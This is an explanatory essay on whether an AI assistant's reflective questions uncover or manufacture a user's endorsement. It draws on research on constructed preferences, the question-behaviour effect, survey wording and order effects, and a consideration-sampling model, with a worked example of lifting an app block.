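# Whether Prompting a User to Reflect Reveals an Existing Endorsement or Creates One

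## What it means to find an endorsement or to create one

A reflective question asks a person to examine whether they stand behind a desire, choice or value. Counsellors, doctors and survey researchers ask such questions, and an AI assistant can ask one during an ordinary task. Psychologists who study judgment have found that answers to questions about values often depend on how the questioner asks them. An answer that looks like a report of an existing view may therefore come from someone who had no settled view until they were asked, and an assistant that acts on such an answer is acting on a view it helped to create.

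Suppose a user set a month-long block on her social media apps, and tonight she asks her assistant to lift it. If the assistant asks, "Would the you who set this block agree?", she remembers why she set it and says to leave it on. If it instead asks, "What do you want now?", she says she wants it off. The two questions lead to opposite actions, and in practice the assistant will probably ask only one of them.

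The two questions are about different things, and both answers could be true. Her earlier self might well object, and she might well want the apps back. The assistant goes wrong if it treats either answer as settling whether, having thought about it, she endorses lifting the block tonight.

That further question is about *endorsement*, which is a person's approval of one of their own desires, choices or values. The user can want to scroll and still disapprove of wanting to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would describe this as a conflict between a desire and a desire about that desire. *Reflective endorsement* is the endorsement a person gives, or would give, after thinking it over.

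*Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to state a preference, value or endorsement, including a survey item or a chat message. A related term in medicine is "values clarification". *Clarifying Values*, a systematic review of research on decision support for patients, defines it as sorting out what matters to someone in a given health decision. The review notes that these methods overlap substantially with the preference elicitation that health economists do. Much the same procedure can therefore be seen as measuring what patients want or as helping them work it out.

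*Accessibility* is how readily a thought comes to mind when someone answers a question. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson propose that a person making a choice queries memory several times in sequence, mostly without noticing, and that the order of the queries affects what the person recalls. A homeowner naming a selling price thinks first of what is good about the house, while a buyer may start with the drawbacks. Whatever comes to mind first also makes competing thoughts harder to recall for a while, much as hearing your old phone number can make you forget the new one. If Weber and Johnson are right, the question about the self who set the block brings up lost evenings and a resolution, and the question about now brings up a dull night and an unread message from a friend, even if neither question contains anything false.

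### Why an assistant would want a reflective answer

The assistant can lift the block, refuse, or delay, say until morning. Lifting it may satisfy a passing urge but undermine a plan the user cares about more. Refusing overrules an adult about her own phone, perhaps because of a plan she has since outgrown. Delay is a good compromise only if she would be glad of it later. The right choice therefore depends on what she endorses, which the assistant doesn't know.

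Developers have begun to write this concern into their instructions for models. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. They ask the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing, without paternalism. They consider reliance on the model acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". They also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell the model to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Asking defers to the user only if her view is still her own after the assistant has asked.

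*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a more formal version of the goal. It starts from the observation that preferences change, so that an action someone wants now may be one they later regret, and an action that feels costly now may be one they later affirm. It then scores a whole course of events by how far the person supports it afterwards:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\,\theta_T)$$

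Here $\tau$ is the course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's state of preference at the time of evaluation $T$, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ is the degree to which the person in that state supports what happened. This definition is narrower than ordinary reflective endorsement because it fixes the standpoint in the future. The verdict also depends on the choice of $T$, as the paper acknowledges. For example, the user may be pleased tomorrow morning that the block came off and sorry about it at the end of the month.

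The formula leaves open how to identify $D_{\text{refl}}$, and *Constructive Alignment* lists this among the things a working version must specify. If the assistant's question tonight helps shape what the user thinks at time $T$, she may sincerely approve of an outcome because of the question. Taken alone, the formula would still give that outcome the highest score.

### Articulated values and basic values

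In his 1991 paper *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out the underlying disagreement by contrasting two views of what people bring to a question. If people hold articulated values, they already have a well-formed view on more or less any question, and the questioner's job is to ask clearly and avoid influencing the answer. If they hold only basic values, they have settled views on familiar matters but must work out other answers from a few general commitments when asked. Fischhoff allowed for positions in between.

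Fischhoff later argued in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) that nobody can know what they want in all possible situations, so people have to build specific preferences from more basic values. As they do this, they look for cues from sources that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative, so counsellors and advertisers can both influence the process.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates the contrast with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, which corresponds to the view that values exist, like body temperature, and can be measured with some error. Another calls them as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The last says the pitches are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence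 favours the last umpire, because supposedly equivalent ways of asking have produced systematically different rankings of the same options. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, say that measuring preferences is better thought of as architecture than as archaeology, and they propose a "building code" for doing it well.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade read Fischhoff and Slovic as implying that people do not have preferences in the economist's sense, and say that people instead have attitudes, in the social psychologist's sense. The economist's sense requires a ranking that stays the same however anyone describes the options or asks about them. This is a demanding test, so the user could fail it on dozens of questions about her phone and still be quite sure that she does not want to spend her nights scrolling.

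She may come to tonight's question with an articulated value, having thought about evenings like this one when she set the block and decided there would be no exceptions. Or she may have only basic values, such as wanting to sleep, wanting to keep up with her friends, and disliking both breaking promises to herself and being managed. Those don't add up to an answer until she weighs them against each other and the facts of tonight. An assistant can mistake the first thing she says for a settled view when she has barely begun to think. It can also assume she is undecided, lead her back through considerations she settled weeks ago, and unsettle them.

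### Four things a reflective question can do

A question can *retrieve* a stance. The user had already decided against exceptions, the question reminds her, and she says so.

A question can also complete an endorsement. The user had no view about tonight, but she had values that bear on it, and the question gets her to put them together. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds on this possibility, citing Fischhoff's 1991 paper for the view that reflection turns latent values into concrete preferences, and uses dialogues with a language model to prompt the reflection. There is decent evidence that people leave things out when nobody prompts them. In three studies of consequential decisions, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that people listing their own objectives omitted nearly half of those they later identified as relevant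 to them. If the user is like these participants, her first answer rests on about half of what she cares about. But identifying an objective as relevant is itself an answer to a question, so the prompt may have helped create some of the "missing" objectives.

Prompting a user to reflect can *manufacture* an endorsement. A manufactured endorsement exists because of how the question was put, and another fair question would not have produced it. A fair question misstates nothing and does not push the user toward one answer. Suppose the user's values leave the matter open. She sides with the block because the assistant happened to mention her earlier self, and she would have sided against it with equal conviction if the assistant had happened to ask about the present instead.

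Finally, it can *displace* an existing stance. Suppose she had thought carefully this afternoon and concluded that the block was a mistake because it cut her off from a sick friend. The question about her earlier self makes her feel caught out, so she drops the request and voices a different, less considered view than the one she held.

Completion and manufacture both involve constructing a preference while answering. They differ in how much the person's values constrain the result, so showing that someone constructed an answer does not show that anything went wrong.

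### Evidence that tells them apart

Four kinds of evidence bear on which of these has happened. The table gives the pattern to expect in clear cases.

| What the question did | Measure taken before it | Other fair wordings | Weeks afterwards | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved a stance | Same stance | Same answer | Same answer | Fits the answer |
| Completed a stance | No stance on this point, but values that bear on it | Same answer | Mostly the same answer | Fits the answer |
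| Manufactured a stance | No stance, or a faint one | Different answers | Often fades, sometimes sticks | Often fails to fit, but may follow the answer if it stuck |
| Displaced a stance | A different stance | Some bring the old stance back | Old stance may return | May fit the old stance |

Agreement across wordings is the most useful of the four because it is the only one that distinguishes completion from manufacture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to the human ratings that developers use to train AI models. In one dataset, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and some of the prompts meant the same thing in different words. Of 281 comparisons between equivalent prompts, 70.8% came within 15 points of each other and 16.7% differed by more than 30. The equivalent prompts came from only three pairs,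 so the rate could easily be different elsewhere.

Knowing that an answer is unstable is not enough to tell why. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no view to report (one had scored a bare exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100), and 14 as constructed preferences, where several reasonable considerations competed. The average swing was similar in both groups (36.5 and 33.1 points), and the researchers told them apart by whether the content gave anyone something to have a view about. They also point out that stable answers can mislead, because someone who reads a key word in an unintended way will still answer consistently. If the user takes "stand behind" to mean "feel no guilt about", her answers will agree with one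 another and still mislead the assistant.

Measuring a user's view before prompting her to reflect distinguishes retrieving an existing endorsement from completing a partial one, and shows whether there was an earlier view to displace. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the priorities people state with the AI responses they reward. A close match between the two may reflect shared wording, or people reconstructing their views to fit a choice they have already made, and the paper proposes asking for preferences before people evaluate anything. But asking earlier could also create the stance it records. Looking at conduct partly avoids this problem. The user set the block before the assistant asked her anything, which is good evidence that she wanted a block then, but weak evidence about whether she wanted exceptions.

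Whether an endorsement lasts and whether the person acts on it tell us less than we might expect about where it came from. Weber and Johnson argue that assessing a preference can change it, and cite experiments in which people who had answered a question about their intentions later behaved differently from people who hadn't been asked. An endorsement created by a question can therefore last, and the person can act on it. If the user keeps her block for the rest of the month after tonight's question, that is consistent with all four possibilities.

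People sometimes reconsider and reach a better view, so a changed answer is not always displacement. If the user's new answer holds up under other fair wordings, and she can say what was wrong with her old one, it is more reasonable to say that she changed her mind.

### Random assignment, control groups and effect size

An assistant cannot run the wording test cleanly on a single user, because she has already thought about the first question when she hears the second. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing groups. Suppose 900 people have set month-long blocks and now want them lifted. Researchers randomly assign 300 to hear the question about the self who set the block, 300 to hear the question about what they want now, and 300 to hear neither. They then ask all 900 whether the block should come off tonight.

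Assigning people to groups by chance is called *random assignment*. It makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as how tired people are. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the question caused the difference. The 300 people who heard neither question are the *control group*. Without them, a researcher could see that the two questions lead to different answers, but could not tell which question had changed people's answers, or whether both had.

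Suppose 35% of the people reminded of their earlier selves want the block lifted, compared with 50% of the control group and 65% of the people asked about the present. Setting sampling error aside, at least 30 in every 100 people would give one answer after the reminder and a different one after the question about the present, but the experiment cannot identify them.

When people answer on a scale, researchers often report a *standardised effect size*, written $d$:

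$$d = \frac{M_{\text{asked}} - M_{\text{control}}}{SD}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average answers. $SD$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average. If people who heard a reflective question rate their support for lifting the block at 58 out of 100 on average, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then $d$ is 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation allows comparisons between studies that used different scales. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

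Even a medium effect leaves the groups overlapping heavily. If answers follow a bell curve and $d$ is 0.4, a randomly chosen person from the asked group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean the question had no effect. $d$ also describes an average, so the same eight-point difference could arise because everyone moved eight points, or because a fifth of the people moved forty points and the rest did not move.

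## Questions about intentions that change later behaviour

Since 1980 psychologists have run experiments in which they ask people whether they intend or expect to do something, then look at what those people do afterwards. *Measurement reactivity* is the general term for changes in attitudes or behaviour caused by measuring people. When answering questions about a behaviour changes that behaviour, researchers call it the *question-behaviour effect*.

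### Predicting that one will vote

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When the request came later, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made none. The predictions greatly overestimated how many people would agree if they hadn't first been asked to predict, but making them brought people's behaviour closer to what they had predicted, so Sherman called the errors "self-erasing". He also found that making a prediction reduced behaviour that people disapprove of. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) gives the rates of that behaviour as 40% among people who had made a prediction and 68% among those who hadn't.

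*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) tested the idea in the 1984 presidential election. The evening before the vote, callers phoned 60 Ohio State University students and checked that they knew where and when to vote. They then asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes, and the callers asked for their most important reason. Turnout in this group was 23 to 25 percentage points higher than among the other 28, depending on how the researchers counted four people who claimed to have voted elsewhere.

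Greenwald and colleagues recognised that this result was fragile. With so few students, a gap much smaller than 23 points could not have been statistically significant, and even the observed gap falls just short of significance after a common correction for small samples. A companion study of 62 unregistered students found a difference of about 10 points in registration, which could easily be due to chance. The callers had also taken students' full names and said they might ring back, so some students may have felt they had made a promise.

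Later tests were larger and mostly found smaller effects or none. In *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988) found that asking people whether they would vote had no effect on turnout in Seattle's 1986 general election, where 87% of the control group voted anyway. In a primary the next year, turnout clearly rose only among the 126 people who had voted in three of the previous five elections, a pattern the researchers had not predicted.

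Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the 1984 study with a more representative group of voters and found no evidence of an effect. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, interviewers randomly assigned 1,160 voters to predict whether they would vote, to name a reason for voting, to do both, or to do neither. The original study had combined the prediction and the reason. Turnout did not differ significantly between the groups, regardless of voting history.

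The largest test, reported in Nickerson and Rogers's *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (2010), covered 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania before the 2008 presidential primary. The researchers did not try to call most of them, and assigned about 19,400 to each of three phone scripts. One script was a reminder to vote, another added a question about whether the person intended to vote, and the longest also asked what time they would go, where they would come from and what they would be doing beforehand. Callers reached only about a quarter of the people assigned a script, so the researchers scaled up the differences between whole groups to estimate the effect on those who took the call.

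The reminder alone did not raise turnout. The script with the intention question raised it by an estimated 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.5, so the true effect could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about 5 points. The planning script raised turnout by 4.1 points. Nickerson and Rogers agree with those who say the large 1984 effect no longer replicates, and their data make an effect of 23 points unlikely.

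### How large the effect is across studies

Williams, Block and Fitzsimons (2006) asked students whether they intended to exercise, and two months later 26% reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who had not answered the question. The outcome was self-reported, and a student who has said she will exercise has some reason to remember, or claim, that she did. Biased reporting probably doesn't explain the effect in general, though. In *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) found that across the studies they collected, objective measures such as medical records showed an effect at least as large as self-reports did (effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.19).

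Their paper is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into a weighted average. There are at least four others. *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, by Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, includes unpublished work. *The question-behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015) covers only randomised trials on health, and *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updates that review. Wilding and colleagues covered the widest range of questions. All five report effects on the same scale as $d$.

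| Review | What it pooled | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 studies, published and unpublished | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests of intention and prediction questions | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests, including questions about past behaviour | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomised comparisons on health behaviour | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
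| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised comparisons on health behaviour | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |

If half of people would do something without being asked about their intentions, an effect of 0.24 from asking raises that to about 61%, and an effect of 0.06 raises it to about 53%.

The 37 health tests in Wood and colleagues' own collection averaged 0.29, which suggests that health behaviour is not simply harder to shift. The design of the studies matters more. Wilding and colleagues found an average of 0.07 in randomised controlled trials and 0.20 in other designs. They also rated each study for risk of bias, meaning flaws such as letting researchers know who was in which group, and found an average of 0.07 where the risk was low and 0.20 elsewhere.

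Effects also differed by setting, averaging 0.38 in laboratory studies and 0.17 in field studies in Wood and colleagues' data. Nearly all the laboratory studies measured behaviour straight after the question, while hardly any field studies did, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the effect fading and how much from participants trying to please an experimenter who is still in the room. In timing, at least, the case of the user who wants her app block lifted is closer to the laboratory studies, because her assistant would be asking seconds before she acts.

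The measured effect also depends on whom the researchers count. Many people never return a posted questionnaire, and those who do were probably keener on the behaviour to begin with. Across seven studies that reported results both ways, the average effect was 0.42 when counting only people who completed the questionnaire and 0.08 when counting everyone assigned to get one. The Seattle election shows how strong this selection can be, even before any question could have made a difference. Turnout was 87% among people who agreed to a short phone interview and 48% among those for whom the researchers could find no working number.

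In Wood and colleagues' data, the effect also varied with the kind of question. Asking people to predict their behaviour had an average effect of 0.29, while asking about their intentions had an effect of 0.12, which was not distinguishable from zero. However, the intention studies all took place in the field, mostly with long delays, so the difference may not be due to the kind of question alone.

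Finally, journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 studies were missing from the record and that including them would lower their average effect to 0.15. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plans before starting, makes null results harder to hide. Miles and colleagues found that six preregistered trials, with 59,053 participants, had an average effect of −0.02, compared with 0.09 for the other 37.

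Miles and colleagues still think the effect is probably genuine, though small and inconsistent, partly because an effect of 0.07 remained in trials with a low risk of bias. The preregistered trials are also an imperfect test, because two of them, including one with 39,538 participants, added questions about how much people would regret not acting. Wood and colleagues found smaller effects in studies with such questions, possibly because people resent them as manipulative. Even so, a routine questionnaire is likely to have very little effect on what people do weeks later.

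### Proposed mechanisms

One of the four main explanations researchers give for how a question could change behaviour is accessibility. To say whether you will do something, you have to think about how you feel about it, and that attitude then comes to mind more easily when you have the chance to act. Several experiments have found more accessible attitudes among people who had answered an intention question, but others found no difference. Accessibility also doesn't easily explain lasting effects. Godin and colleagues (2008) found more blood donation among experienced donors a year after a questionnaire, by which time any increase in accessibility should have worn off. However, Rodrigues and colleagues found four other health trials with results at twelve months, and none showed an effect.

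Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's beliefs and actions don't fit together. A question about flossing reminds people both that they ought to floss and that they haven't been doing it, and flossing relieves the discomfort. Wilding and colleagues describe an experiment in which Conner and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire about bowel cancer screening. People returned 97.8% of screening kits after this questionnaire and 94.5% after an unrelated one. When they were offered £5 to complete the screening questionnaire, they returned 94.3%. According to the dissonance explanation, being paid gives people an outside reason for having answered, so they have less discomfort to relieve. But the payment could also have made the questionnaire feel like a chore unconnected with screening, and no published study of the effect has measured dissonance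 directly.

Mental simulation is the explanation closest to Sherman's own. People answering the question picture themselves carrying out the behaviour, and if this is easy, they take it as a sign that they are likely to do it. In *When Questions Change Behavior*, Levav and Fitzsimons asked business students how likely they were to floss in the next two weeks. These students later reported flossing 6.3 times on average, compared with 4.1 in a control group and 4.2 among students asked about a classmate's flossing, which is harder to picture.

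The fluency explanation is similar but concerns the decision itself. A person who has already thought through whether to act finds it easier to think it through again, and mistakes this ease for an inclination to act. If so, the effect should be larger when the question closely matches the later behaviour.

Wood and colleagues tested all four mechanisms by scoring each study for how strongly each one should have operated in it, then checking whether higher scores went with larger effects. Higher dissonance scores did not, and neither did a closer match between question and behaviour. Effects were larger where the behaviour should have been harder to picture, the opposite of what the simulation account predicts. Higher accessibility scores did go with larger effects, but they explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies and no longer predicted effect size once the analysis took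 other features into account.

That is little support for any of the explanations, but it is also weak evidence against them, because the scores were judgements of how a typical participant would have felt, made by people reading about the studies afterwards. Spangenberg and colleagues, using different studies and categories, reported varying degrees of support for mechanisms based on attitudes, consistency, fluency and motivation. Different mechanisms may well operate in different settings, and averaging across those settings would then hide each one.

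### Activating an attitude or creating a commitment

Suppose the assistant asks the user whether she will keep her block, she says yes, and she then keeps it longer than she would have if she hadn't been asked. She may already have disliked spending her evenings scrolling, and the question reminded her of this at the right moment. Or she may have had no view, said yes because it sounded respectable, and then felt bound by her answer.

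The two possibilities predict different behaviour when someone's attitude and answer disagree. If the question activates an attitude, people who dislike a behaviour but politely say they will do it should do less of it after being asked. If answering creates a commitment, they should do more. A researcher can test this by measuring attitudes first, asking a random half of the participants about their intentions, and checking whether being asked leads people who dislike the behaviour to do more or less of it.

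Much of the evidence suggests that asking about intentions activates existing attitudes. Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004) found that asking people about their purchase intentions made them more likely to choose a brand they liked and less likely to choose one they disliked. Conner and colleagues (2011) found a stronger effect among people who reported positive attitudes, and in one of their studies the questions reduced the behaviour among people with negative ones. In the Seattle primary, about 75% of the people who seldom voted predicted that they would vote, yet asking them barely changed their turnout. If making the prediction were enough to commit people to voting, their turnout should have risen more.

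In 1988, Greenwald and colleagues argued from their results that the technique compares well ethically with other forms of influence, because it depends on people already seeing the act as desirable and brings their actions closer to their values. But they also attributed people's predictions to a kind of vanity, a wish to look good to the caller and to themselves. Someone who says yes for that reason may be expressing what she thinks the caller values more than what she values herself.

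There is also evidence that questions can create something new. In an experiment by Kahneman and Snell, people predicted which of three sequences of tones they would choose over 60 trials. Their later choices shifted towards their predictions, compared with the choices of people who had made no predictions. Hardly anyone already has an attitude to tone sequences that a question could activate, and no answer is obviously more respectable than the others.

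Another test is to vary the wording of the question. Levav and Fitzsimons randomly assigned undergraduates to a control group or to estimate how likely they were to eat, not to eat, or to avoid fatty food that week, and later offered them cookies or rice cakes. In the control group 92% took the cookies, compared with 65% in the "eat" group, 68% in the "not eat" group and 38% in the "avoid" group. If the questions had simply activated a dislike of fatty food, all three should have had much the same effect. If these percentages held generally, at least 27 in every 100 students would choose differently after "avoid" than after "eat". But each group had only about 25 students, and the difference between "eat" and "avoid" falls just short of statistical significance.

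Measuring attitudes first may change them, so a record of what people did earlier can be a better starting point. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996) asked people whether they were likely to buy a car in the next six months, without naming a brand. Among car owners, the question increased purchases of the brand they already had, while among non-owners it increased purchases of brands with a large market share. Levav and Fitzsimons report the explanation that owners had a ready liking for their own brand and non-owners for whatever was heavily advertised. The question therefore drew on experience among owners, but perhaps on little more than familiarity among non-owners.

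Another solution is the Solomon four-group design, which Rodrigues and colleagues recommend for trials where early measurements might interfere with the treatment. Researchers would measure attitudes beforehand in half the participants, then ask about intentions in half of each group. If the intention question has the same effect in both groups, the earlier measurement isn't causing that effect. The eight tests with this design in Wilding and colleagues' review had an average effect of 0.02, but the interval, from −0.13 to 0.17, is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

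Researchers can also vary whether anyone hears the answer. A commitment to another person should be stronger when people answer face to face than when they answer on a form. Wood and colleagues found no such difference (0.22 with personal contact and 0.24 without), although only 12 of their tests involved contact. Wilding and colleagues found effects of 0.23 for questions asked face to face and 0.06 for questions sent by post. Since the studies differed in many other ways, an experiment that randomly assigned people to answer in public or in private would be more informative than either comparison.

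The questions in the Pennsylvania election study plausibly helped people complete an intention they already had. Planning questions asked by phone raised turnout by 9.1 points among people who were the only eligible voter in their household and had no detectable effect on anyone else. These people were also more likely to answer "don't know" when asked about their plans. Nickerson and Rogers suggest, though only after seeing the result, that people who live with other voters had already talked through the arrangements. If that is right, the questions helped people who meant to vote but hadn't worked out how.

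Even a clear case of activation would not show that people endorse what they go on to do. Williams, Block and Fitzsimons also asked students about illegal drug use, and found that asking increased it. The students may have acted on an existing attraction to drugs, which some may well have wished they didn't feel.

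## Survey answers that depend on question order and wording

Survey researchers were comparing versions of the same question decades before psychologists asked students whether they would vote. They usually use a split ballot, in which a random half of the sample hears one version and the rest hear another. An *order effect* is a difference in answers caused by which question came first, and a *wording effect* is a difference caused by phrasing when the substance of the question is the same. These experiments measure what people say rather than what they do later.

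### Clinton and Gore, in both orders

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they thought President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and the rest about Gore first. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was honest and trustworthy, compared with 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was asked about first, but 3 points when each was asked about second. David Moore included the results in a 2002 review of order effects, and Wang and Busemeyer (2013) reanalysed them in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*.

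Psychologists call this *assimilation*, because the judgement of the second man moved towards the judgement of the first. The opposite is called *contrast*. Gallup found an example of contrast in 1995, when it asked the same question about two Republican leaders, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Among people who answered yes or no, the share saying yes for Gingrich fell from 48% to 41% when he came second, while Dole's share rose from 69% to 71% when he came second, a change small enough to be chance.

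*Social Judgment and Attitudes* (Schwarz, 2000) offers an explanation for both effects. To judge something, people form a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with. A favourable thought makes the judgement more favourable if it goes into the picture, but less favourable if it goes into the standard. Clinton and Gore ran the same administration, so thoughts about one plausibly became part of the picture of the other, while Dole may have set a standard that Gingrich didn't meet. But Dole and Gingrich led the same party, and it would have been hard to predict which pair would show which effect.

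The same uncertainty applies to the user who wants her app block lifted. If her assistant first asks about the worst night she ever spent scrolling, she might see tonight as the start of another bad night, or as harmless by comparison.

People also sometimes leave out of a second answer what they covered in the first, and this *subtraction* is one source of contrast. *Contrast Effects and Subtraction in Part-Whole Questions* describes a telephone experiment with 1,699 people in Oregon and Idaho, whose answers about their state's economy depended on whether they had just answered a similar question about the local economy. Those who had may have taken the state question to mean the rest of the state.

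An earlier survey question can change a later answer without distorting it. Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) describes a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people first asked whether Russia should let American reporters in, which most favoured. The first question probably reminded people that they believed in treating both sides alike. If so, many of them completed a view by applying a principle they already held, and 73% may be the better estimate of what Americans would have endorsed on reflection. Others may have agreed only because they felt pressure to be consistent.

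### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published the results of a split ballot about free speech. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* gives the two questions as "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the same sentence with "forbid" in place of "allow". Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said the country should not allow such speeches, but only 54% said it should forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same asymmetry in later surveys, published in 1981.

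Rugg thought "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, which would mean the wording changed what people were thinking about. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, proposed instead that the gap comes from people who are indifferent. Someone who wants neither to ban the speeches nor to give them official approval can consistently say no to both questions. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this. Under this explanation, Rugg's figures would mean that 54% wanted a ban, 25% wanted to permit the speeches, and 21% had no strong wish either way.

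Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, distinguishes two stages at which wording could affect an answer. It could affect which attitude people find when they search their minds, or only how they translate that attitude into a yes or a no. Hippler and Schwarz attribute the effect mostly to translation. An indifferent user could then answer no to both "Should I remove the block?" and "Should I keep the block?", and an assistant that asked either question could mistake the answer for a preference.

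These effects have replicated more reliably than many in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten of the effects replicated consistently. Those ten included the forbid/allow wording effect and the reciprocity order effect from the reporters experiment. Not every change of wording matters, though. In Zaller's *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (1990), framing a question differently changed the pattern of support in only two of four issue areas.

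### Opinions about a law that didn't exist

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act." About a third gave an opinion on it, but when interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer, about one in ten did. Schuman and Presser got similar results with two real bills that hardly anyone had heard of.

Tom Smith, in *Educated Don't Knows*, suggests several reasons besides pure invention why people answer survey questions about fictitious issues. Some confuse the issue with something real, some guess at its meaning, and some hide their ignorance of an issue they think is real. Tom Smith found that less educated people answered such questions more often, but that the difference disappeared when the interviewer offered "no opinion" as a choice. *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant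 minority of the British public would also evaluate policy issues that don't exist.

A person who guesses at a question's meaning may still be drawing on a real attitude. If she opposes the Public Affairs Act because she distrusts the government and the act sounds like more of it, her answer shows that distrust, not an opinion of the act itself. The fall from a third to a tenth also suggests a simple precaution. An assistant that asks "Do you really stand behind this?" could mention that "I haven't decided" is a possible answer, since the question otherwise invites a yes or a no. The user might then find it easier to admit that she is undecided.

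### Answers as samples of considerations

Zaller and Feldman's paper offers a model that covers most of these results. They define a *consideration* as a reason for favouring one side of an issue. They assume that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues and answer a question by averaging the ones that are salient at that moment. They also assume that chance partly determines which considerations are salient, but that those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to come to mind.

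To check the first assumption, Zaller and Feldman used a survey in which interviewers spoke to 457 people in May 1987 and to 360 of them again in June. The interviewers asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and recorded what people said was on their minds. Between 36% and 48% of people, depending on the issue, showed some ambivalence when interviewers asked for these thoughts right after an answer. About three quarters did when interviewers asked before the answer, in a way meant to bring out more ideas.

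One teacher in the survey emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict either time. This was typical. Conflict across the two interviews predicted who would change their answer, but conflict within a single interview hardly did. A user who sounds certain may therefore be certain only about the considerations that have occurred to her so far.

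The model is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose the user has ten considerations about her block, six for keeping it and four against. When the assistant asks, three of them come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. There are 120 ways to pick three considerations from ten, and in 80 of them at least two favour keeping the block:

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{\binom{6}{3} + \binom{6}{2}\binom{4}{1}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{20 + 60}{120} \approx 0.67$$

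So she says "keep" 67% of the time when the question is neutral. Now suppose the assistant's wording reminds her of one of her six reasons for keeping the block, such as the evenings she lost before she set it. That reason takes one of the three places, and she draws the other two from the remaining nine. She asks to lift the block only if both of those are reasons against keeping it, which is true of 6 of the 36 possible pairs, so she says "keep" 83% of the time. If the wording instead reminds her of one of her four reasons against, such as a friend's unread message, she says "keep" only if both of the other reasons favour keeping the block, which is true of 15 of the 36 pairs, or 42%.

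All the considerations in this example are her own, and neither wording contains anything false. Yet among people with her mix of reasons, at least 41% would give opposite answers depending on which wording they saw. After the unfavourable wording, most of them would ask to lift the block, even though most of their reasons support keeping it.

How much the wording matters depends on how evenly the considerations divide:

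| Considerations for and against keeping the block | "Keep" after a neutral question | "Keep" when the wording supplies one for | "Keep" when the wording supplies one against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 72% | 28% |
| 6 and 4 | 67% | 83% | 42% |
| 8 and 2 | 93% | 97% | 78% |
| 9 and 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

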